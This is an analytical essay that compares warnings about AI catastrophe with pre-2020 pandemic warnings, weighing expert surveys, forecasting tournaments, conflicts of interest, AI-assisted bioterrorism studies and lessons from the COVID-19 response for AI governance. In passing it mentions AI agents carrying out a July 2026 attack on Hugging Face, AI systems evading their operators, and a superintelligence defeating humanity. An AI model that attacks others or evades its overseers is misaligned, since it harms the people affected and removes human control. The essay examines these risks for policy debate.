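Before 2020, pandemic specialists agreed that there would be another pandemic, though they argued about which virus would cause it and how bad it would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal for a worldwide halt, describes a similar "broad consensus" among AI researchers that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers put the chance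 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, while the other 62% put it lower.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it used four versions of the question about extinction or a similar loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

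A larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named an existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something more likely, just as most people worry more about money than about dying in a car crash. The 3% also excludes other answers about AI risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11%, and another 4% named keeping AI under control.

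Both surveys may have attracted an unrepresentative group. Grace says 15% of the people her team contacted took part, against 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everybody who started the survey, and only about 4% of those invited gave answers that were analysed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to answer Grace's questions because he thought many were written from a doomer's point of view. Grace replies that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the result, but it also suggests that for many respondents the 5% was a quick guess.

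The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years if nothing changed. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that people in aviation or nuclear power would consider such risks intolerable.

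The definition of a catastrophe explains much of this. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and the output lost to COVID-19 was about 138 times that financial threshold. The risks also included environmental harm and unemployment. The experts agreed that AI could do very serious damage soon, which is a much weaker claim than that it could end humanity.

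Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk professionally. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people due to attend a 2026 meeting on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100. A critic commented that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos to read before polling them. Those who study the danger most may have learned that it is serious, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought so. The same doubt applies to virologists, but it matters less because people outside the field can look up past pandemics.

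### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify an estimate only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers rely on past cases, but AI extinction has none that are close enough. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess in this case.

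People can normally check a forecaster's judgement against past results, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which one was better. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record without anyone noticing the error.

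They add that estimates of the risk are probably too high, since people tend to enter the field because they believe AI will transform the world. They also argue that a government owes people a justification for limiting what they may do, and that a number nobody can explain is not a justification. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject limits on AI development because they think such limits would probably increase the risk.

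A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that limits on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. By the same reasoning, a policy should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, and it removes much of the support for their policy conclusion, though it doesn't affect their criticism of the numbers.

Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because leaving AI alone is also a bet about the future. She accepts that researchers' guesses are unreliable, but says they at least disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people track who has been right about AI progress. That helps with questions that are settled within a few years, but not with extinction.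 In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little evidence and thinks expert guesses may still be the best available, but wants analysts to describe uncertainty in ways other than a single probability.

The objection counts much more against a precise figure than against a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor call the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement "admirably blunt" for leaving numbers out, though they strongly disagree with it. The objection does identify a real difference between AI and natural pandemics, since forecasters can draw on a history of natural pandemics. But it applies almost as strongly to a pandemic that someone deliberately causes with an engineered virus, which has never happened either.

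### What forecasters said about AI and about pathogens

A tournament held from June to October 2022 allows a direct comparison between AI and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and specialists in various dangers. They spent months trying to change one another's minds, mostly without success. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* is the source for the pathogen figures. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

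| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction caused by natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |

The gap between specialists and superforecasters is not unique to AI, though people often cite it as a sign that AI specialists exaggerate. Specialists also gave higher figures for pathogens, and the widest gap was over extinction from engineered ones. The two groups agreed on a question where history is a better guide, both expecting about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

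By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

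Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all subjects. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must use such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', but it does not show that the specialists are right about extinction. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about the long term as those who did badly, so the scores don't help decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

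If AI progress is slow, the median expert on the Institute's 2026 panel sees a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The estimate rises to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the forecasters of 2022 underestimated that speed.

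For the smaller disaster of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, experts gave a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. The panel closed a month before the July attack, so these answers don't take it into account. Some members doubted that an AI disaster would reach the worst level, because they expected smaller ones to lead to protective rules first. South Korea's response to MERS supports that expectation, but Britain's failure to learn from the same disease weakens it.

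### Who gains from the warnings

In a September 2026 article, which Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether AI companies' talk of doom was accurate or a way to raise their value before selling shares. She guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

The people who warned of pandemics had a financial interest too. Virologists and health agencies would have received much of the money they asked governments to spend, but they were still right about the danger, as COVID-19 showed.

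Virologists who warned about pandemics were not selling what they warned about, but several people who warn about AI run companies that make it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. An investor could easily take such statements as praise for a very powerful product.

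The head of an AI company might well warn about AI even if there were no danger, so such warnings are weak evidence. A company would have much less reason to falsely report that its agents had attacked another business, because the admission would hurt the company and the victim could contradict it. Warnings that call for strict regulation of the speaker's own company fall somewhere in between, since rules cost the company money but may also keep out smaller rivals.

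O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology they assess. The same scepticism should apply to people who say AI is safe, because companies also profit when the public is not worried.

Safety groups have different interests. They depend on donors who share their concern, and Narayanan and Kapoor think giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. METR, the testing organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Grace says money for her surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone.

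The best check is the opinion of people with less at stake. Grace's team compared groups of respondents, including people in industry and in universities, and every group's median was at least 5%. Superforecasters have no product to sell, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about AI. The superforecasters think a serious AI disaster by 2050 is more likely than not, and in 2022 they thought extinction very unlikely. The views of people with less at stake therefore support the moderate warnings much better than the extreme ones.

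### A danger that people choose to build

A virus can start a pandemic whether or not anybody wants it to, but AI exists only because people build it, and they build it because it is useful. In the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and fewer than 1% thought it could do no good. Measures against a virus may be expensive, but nobody would miss the virus itself, whereas limits on AI would also take away things that people want.

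Governments could in principle stop companies from building a dangerous AI, whereas no government could have stopped every virus from jumping from animals to people. But a halt would require every relevant company and government to cooperate, according to the 2025 proposal for one. Peter Slattery, who worked on the study of 272 experts, says competition gives companies and governments little reason to slow down, so treaties and other collective measures may become necessary.

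Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that measuring how much a precaution reduces a risk requires knowing the risk without it. For an asteroid, that is the chance of an impact if nobody acts. AI has no comparable baseline, because it poses a risk only if people build it. Companies also try to make their models controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what AI without any safety work would look like.

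This problem affects the study of 272 experts, who thought that practical safety measures would reduce the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to 5. If they are right, premise 3 has a counterpart for AI, and acting would prevent much of the harm. But their estimates depend on what each expert imagined would happen without those measures.

How much this weakens premise 4 depends on the precaution proposed. The people who warned of pandemics asked for stockpiles, laboratories, vaccine research and exercises, which interfere with very little. Tests of AI models and investigations like METR's also interfere with very little. A halt to AI development is more like a ban on air travel. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board saw air travel as part of the danger, but it did not ask anyone to stop flying.

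### When AI helps someone make a pathogen

Some warnings about AI are also warnings about pandemics. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes an attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature, and says the result could be as damaging as COVID-19 or much worse. Gates warned of the same danger in January 2026. The COVID-19 precedent fits this danger better than it fits any other feared from AI, because the defences would be much the same as for a natural pandemic.

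In 2026, some warnings about AI concerned its use to create pathogens. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their country while asking its model Claude for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Scientists have also used AI to produce new viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates an effective weapon. However, MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that many scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. It also describes a drug-discovery program that, run in reverse, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but toxic molecules do not spread from person to person, so this example has little bearing on pandemics.

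In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported 46 experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

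GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* works through the stages of an attack by one person. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as flu, and helped them plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The author puts the added toll at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A 1% yearly chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 amounts to about 220,000 expected deaths a year. On these figures, AI would noticeably increase the danger, but natural pandemics would still account for most of it. The estimate leaves out attacks by states and groups, and would be higher if AI also helped people discover new viruses.

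Both sets of figures assume that AI gives practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that tested this assumption. For eight weeks, 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. About five of those who had only the internet (6.6%) completed the three main tasks, compared with about four of those who could also use AI models (5.2%).

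Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. After seeing the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

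Experts in this field underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test, but they also assumed too readily that it would help beginners with lab work. The trial's results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but AI has improved a great deal since, and so few people succeeded in either group that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Respondents said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. Governments would therefore learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another survey of opinion.

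The forecasts also support acting. In the 2025 study, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures cost little compared with halting AI, and screening DNA orders would also help against attackers who don't use AI. In this case, premise 4 is well supported on what would happen after a release and which measures would help, but it is weaker on how often such attacks will happen, because no one has yet caused a pandemic on purpose.

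## What the response to COVID suggests about the response to AI

The response to COVID-19 is also a reason to expect governments to handle AI badly. Victoria Krakovna drew this lesson in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. She wrote it in 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, and called it fairly speculative.

Krakovna was responding to the hope that AI will be easier to manage if it improves gradually. She used a definition by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, under which progress is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even this "gradual" progress would be extremely fast.

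### Three chances to prepare

Gradual progress should let people learn from weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive. Krakovna compares the weaker systems to SARS. Institutions learned something from that outbreak, but the lessons did not apply well to COVID-19, which spread through people without symptoms. Advanced AI may similarly differ from earlier AI in ways that make old remedies fail.

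There should be warning signs before a loss of control over AI, as there were before COVID-19 reached the West. Most Western governments wasted at least a month while the virus was spreading in China. Krakovna finds this discouraging because the measures they could have taken were cheap and the danger was well known, whereas loss of control over AI is harder to picture and less well understood.

Even if AI progresses gradually, people may also not use the extra time to agree that they have a problem. In March 2020, many people were still calling the virus overblown or no worse than flu. Anyone who acted early risked looking hysterical, and dismissing the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna expects the same with AI, partly because people tend to decide that each new ability is not real AI after all. She concludes that unless institutions improve first, gradual progress may not be much safer than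 a sudden leap.

Her account fits most governments, but South Korea and Taiwan had learned from earlier outbreaks and acted on the first signs of COVID-19.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter about AI safety research, agreed in the comments that the response to COVID-19 had been poor. But he gave three reasons to doubt that it was a good guide to how people would respond to AI.

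Shah's first argument was that the pandemic brought problems nobody had recently experienced, such as worldwide shortages of supplies. With AI, he expected the underlying causes of misbehaviour to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so researchers could work on them early. A forum member called Raemon asked which unknown facts had prevented anyone from preparing, and listed failures to deal with familiar problems. For example, Raemon said that American regulators had held up testing, and that governments had waited three weeks to lock down even though simple arithmetic showed they needed to. Shah agreed, and added a note to his comment that novelty did not explain the failure.

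Shah kept his other two objections. One was that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if gradual progress allows several years to respond. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions.

Governments took two months to act once the COVID-19 outbreak was under way, but they did much worse in the years before 2020, when they had warnings but no crisis. Britain had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and the arrival of the virus, and did not finish acting on most of the exercise's lessons. If governments get years of warning about AI without an emergency, the period before 2020 is a closer parallel than the first months of the outbreak.

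Shah's remaining objection was that AI safety aims at prevention. Researchers hope to find and correct flaws in weaker systems before anyone deploys a dangerous one, whereas governments in 2020 were responding to a virus that already existed. A fair comparison would therefore look at what governments could have done before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and judge them only on what they knew then. Shah said he didn't know enough epidemiology to say whether any worthwhile measures had been available.

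He was right about the standard, but most governments do not meet it. Before the pandemic, economists had estimated that preparation was cheap compared with the expected losses, and many governments had fallen short of their own targets. Krakovna added that pandemics are partly preventable too, through safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals that carry viruses. Shah replied that such steps make pandemics less likely but cannot eliminate them.

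A commenter named Matthew argued that the virus, which appeared suddenly, was more like a sudden leap in AI than gradual progress. Krakovna agreed that the events of 2020 were a better match for AI progress over a period of months, and that the general lack of readiness before 2020 was the part relevant to gradual progress. She said she was not very confident in the analogy overall. The pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only slightly, because she had not thought highly of institutions to begin with.

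Shah was more hopeful. He was willing to defend a probability of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, if AI progressed gradually. His reason was that governments could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible.

Krakovna later added examples from the rest of the pandemic. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and Canada and the UK banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that small AI disasters would teach institutions to respond better. This hope depends on later disasters resembling earlier ones. Omicron was a new form of a virus that governments had been fighting for nearly two years, but an AI system that evades its operators may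 have little in common with the last one that caused trouble.

### The strength of the late reaction

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, another LessWrong post from 2020, draws a more encouraging lesson from the same events ("X-risks" are threats to humanity's existence). The writer had expected the poor planning, but not how strongly people reacted once the danger was plain. On 1 March 2020, one forum member predicted between 190 million and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but more people obeyed than they expected.

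Early in the pandemic, each infected person passed the virus to three or four others on average. European lockdowns brought this number down to between 0.6 and 0.8, low enough for the epidemic to shrink. In the United States, where the response was less coordinated, the number stayed close to 1 for months. The writer suggests that it stayed there because people became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell.

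How much such a reaction achieves depends on the size of the danger. Suppose fear alone, without any planning, cuts transmission by two-thirds. If each infected person would otherwise have infected two others, the epidemic dies out. If the number would have been three, the epidemic stops growing. But if it would have been eight, each person still infects about 2.7 others, and the epidemic grows very fast.

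The writer imagines a couple of years in which most people ignore warnings about AI, followed by sudden alarm and a rush of bans, either just before the crisis or just too late. A commenter pointed out that people stayed at home in 2020 in large part to protect themselves. An AI company that stops alone gets no such protection. Another commenter expected a late ban to last a few years at most, since researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to build the same systems.

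*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later LessWrong post that looked back over the entire pandemic, advised readers to expect a middling outcome and to give less weight to both extinction and a worldwide ban, because humanity usually muddles through with partial solutions. It also predicted that misinformation would spread as soon as AI affected politics, and that AI, like COVID-19, would be here to stay even if it killed millions.

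A reader replied that the middling outcome might itself be extinction. If AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone or worse, then a typical future is one in which that happens. The record of past crises cannot show whether this is right, because no one would have survived to record a crisis that killed everyone. The record is a better guide to smaller AI disasters, which people would survive and argue about as they did about COVID-19.

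### Preparedness since COVID-19

Krakovna and Shah made their arguments during the pandemic. More than six years of evidence is now available on whether governments prepared better after the warnings came true.

WHO's members have made some legal progress. In May 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) says the changes strengthened outbreak detection and improved access to money and medical supplies. On 20 May 2025 the members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding.

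The agreement does not bind anyone yet. According to WHO, countries cannot sign and ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. The annex was due for approval at the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting, in May 2026, but members agreed to keep talking (Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*). In November they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had wanted a deal on sharing genetic sequences by September 2020.

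Governments also negotiated a non-binding political declaration at the United Nations. A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), has them admit that the world is "still insufficiently prepared". They had planned to adopt the declaration by consensus in September, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The General Assembly passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026).

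Governments have been more willing to sign agreements on pandemic preparedness than to fund it. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, but Congress did not pass the plan. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, had received about $3.1 billion by late 2025, a tenth of what the World Bank and WHO estimate those countries and shared international work need every year.

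The GPMB's latest assessment, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), concludes that the world "is not safer from pandemics". It found that new efforts had improved some kinds of preparedness, but that political division, ecological damage and more travel had cancelled out the gains. Development aid was falling to levels last seen in 2009. The Board closes at the end of 2026 and has called for a permanent body to take over its work.

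The Board's general verdict carries little weight by itself, because the Board also called the world unprepared in 2019, and CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics* reports that it said much the same in October 2025. The Board's vaccine figures are harder to dismiss. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach poor countries, and mpox vaccines took almost two years from the start of the outbreak, even though manufacturers already had one. African countries, however, scored much better in the 2026 edition of the health security index than in 2021, so preparedness has not declined everywhere.

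People have forgotten pandemics before. In March 2020, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Will we make Covid-19 a warning shot or a dud* noted that the 1918 flu quickly dropped out of public discussion and returned only in the 1990s. Even people who had lived through the flu were puzzled by how fast it was forgotten.

### COVID-19 as an unused warning shot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, think the neglect since 2020 is a bad sign. In *Will there be warning shots*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call COVID-19 a warning shot that the world failed to use. Their example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few scientists do this work, they see almost no benefit in it, and many experts thought the pandemic might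 have started with a laboratory accident. They argue that even a small chance of that should have been enough for a ban. Instead, the research continued largely unrestricted, and the subject became more political.

In early 2021, Soares advised people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. He reasoned that if they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, they would not get governments to restrain AI, which has far more money behind it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

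Whether governments banned one kind of research is a narrow test of their response to COVID-19, though. Most of the warnings before 2020 were calls for vaccines, masks and surveillance, and governments could have done well on those without banning the research. The origin of COVID-19 is also still disputed, so the disease is a much clearer warning about pandemics than about laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that the American government seemed inclined to stop paying for gain-of-function work, though other countries had not joined in.

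Several people who replied to Soares thought he was giving up too soon. One listed cases where governments had acted forcefully, sometimes before any disaster: Y2K repairs, asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Another had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and found it easy to have an influence. A third said campaigners outside the AI safety movement expect to spend six to ten years on a major law, and Soares was writing less than three years after the outbreak began. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

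If that reply is correct, COVID-19 adds little to the case for pessimism about AI. If AI is harder than anything governments have managed, that difficulty already justifies pessimism, and a good response to the pandemic would hardly have changed it.

### Which AI disasters would bring a response

Yudkowsky and Soares also think warnings from AI will be harder to interpret than a pandemic. They expect that an AI able to defeat humanity would give no warning, so any disaster people survive will involve a weaker system. Companies could then blame the criminals who used it, or argue that a smarter AI would have refused to help. Yudkowsky and Soares add that shocks often revive plans people already had. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little or nothing to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

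A 2026 analysis on LessWrong, which also favours halting the most advanced AI, examines which events would be effective warnings. To prompt a useful response, an event has to happen early enough, do sudden and obvious harm, and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. The analysis applies most of these tests to five kinds of event.

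| Event | Why it might bring a response | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | The harm would be sudden and enormous | Nobody might be able to prove AI's part, and governments might want more AI to fight disease |
| AI that speeds up the choice of military targets | Commanders would see its power at first hand | Much of it is secret, it arrived gradually, and armies like it |
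| Armed robots that police a crowd | The film would be shocking | People might blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Software that makes drones far deadlier | Defence officials would notice | Each country might want the same software |
| A cyberattack on power or fuel supplies | It would disrupt daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | People already expect such attacks, and companies offer AI as the defence |

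The first row is awkward for anyone who, like Gates, worries most about AI-assisted bioterrorism. Such an attack would be the event most like COVID-19, but governments might respond by spending more on vaccines and doing nothing about AI.

By these standards, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a mixed warning. Nobody disputes that AI agents carried it out, because OpenAI said so, but it hurt nobody and few people outside the industry were affected.

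COVID-19 itself would score highly as a warning about pandemics. It was sudden, it killed millions, people knew a virus was responsible, and experts had plans ready. It brought an enormous response, which faded when the emergency ended. The tests may therefore identify events that would make governments act, but they don't measure whether governments would keep acting.

### Vaccines and emergency money

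Governments that had neglected to prepare for a pandemic still responded to COVID-19 in ways that few people in 2019 would have expected. Britain authorised a vaccine before the end of 2020. The American government paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, accepting that it might have to throw them away.

Governments also found far more money than earlier budgets had provided. Chivers (2021) put the pandemic's cost to the UK at about £300 billion by June 2021. He was writing about proposals from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for guarding against extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and AI. The proposals would have cost less than £50 million a year, so £300 billion would have funded them for at least 6,000 years. If a disaster of that size came once a century, the programme would need to prevent only about 1.7%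 of the damage to cover its cost.

This record counts against the simplest form of Krakovna's prediction, in which institutions are just incompetent. They seem bad at spending small sums on a danger before it arrives and much better at spending huge sums afterward. A country that discovered an AI system doing serious damage might well respond just as vigorously.

Whether emergency action would be enough depends on the danger. Even the COVID-19 vaccines relied heavily on earlier research on coronaviruses. There may be no comparable research for an AI system that nobody can control, and more funding could not produce it in a few weeks. Emergency action also comes after the harm has started. It could still save a great many people from an engineered virus or a wave of cyberattacks, but it would save nobody if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence.

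### Using a forgotten lesson to persuade governments

People who use the pandemic to argue for action on AI are trying to persuade officials who lived through COVID-19. If 22 million deaths did not lead governments to pay for lasting protection against the next virus, a comparison with those deaths is unlikely to persuade them to pay for protection against AI.

Chivers reported a more hopeful view in 2021. In the Centre's report, the philosopher Toby Ord and his co-authors pointed out that countries had built the United Nations and the National Health Service while the Second World War was fresh in people's minds. They hoped the pandemic would create a similar opportunity, and that governments would use it to prepare for AI as well as for the next coronavirus. The record on pandemics since then suggests that the opportunity was brief.

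Governments can still act on AI for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. The United States started its programme for testing powerful models without an AI catastrophe to prompt it. Fear of foreign rivals or cyberattacks may move officials more than the memory of a pandemic does.

The gains since 2020 that have lasted best are ones that governments or scientists had to make only once, such as the amended health regulations and the new vaccine technology. Most of the disappointments involve funding that needs approval every year. People who want action on AI might therefore do better to ask for a permanent legal duty, such as compulsory testing before release, than for a budget that a later government can quietly cut. They would also be wise to draft it before any crisis. One commenter on the 2020 post about late reactions argued that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are already available.

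COVID-19 may be the wrong example for some audiences. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people think governments handled the pandemic badly but disagree about which parts. A listener who believes the biggest mistake was ignoring the experts will take the comparison as a reason to act on AI, but one who believes it was lockdown may hear a warning against governments acting out of fear and become harder to persuade.
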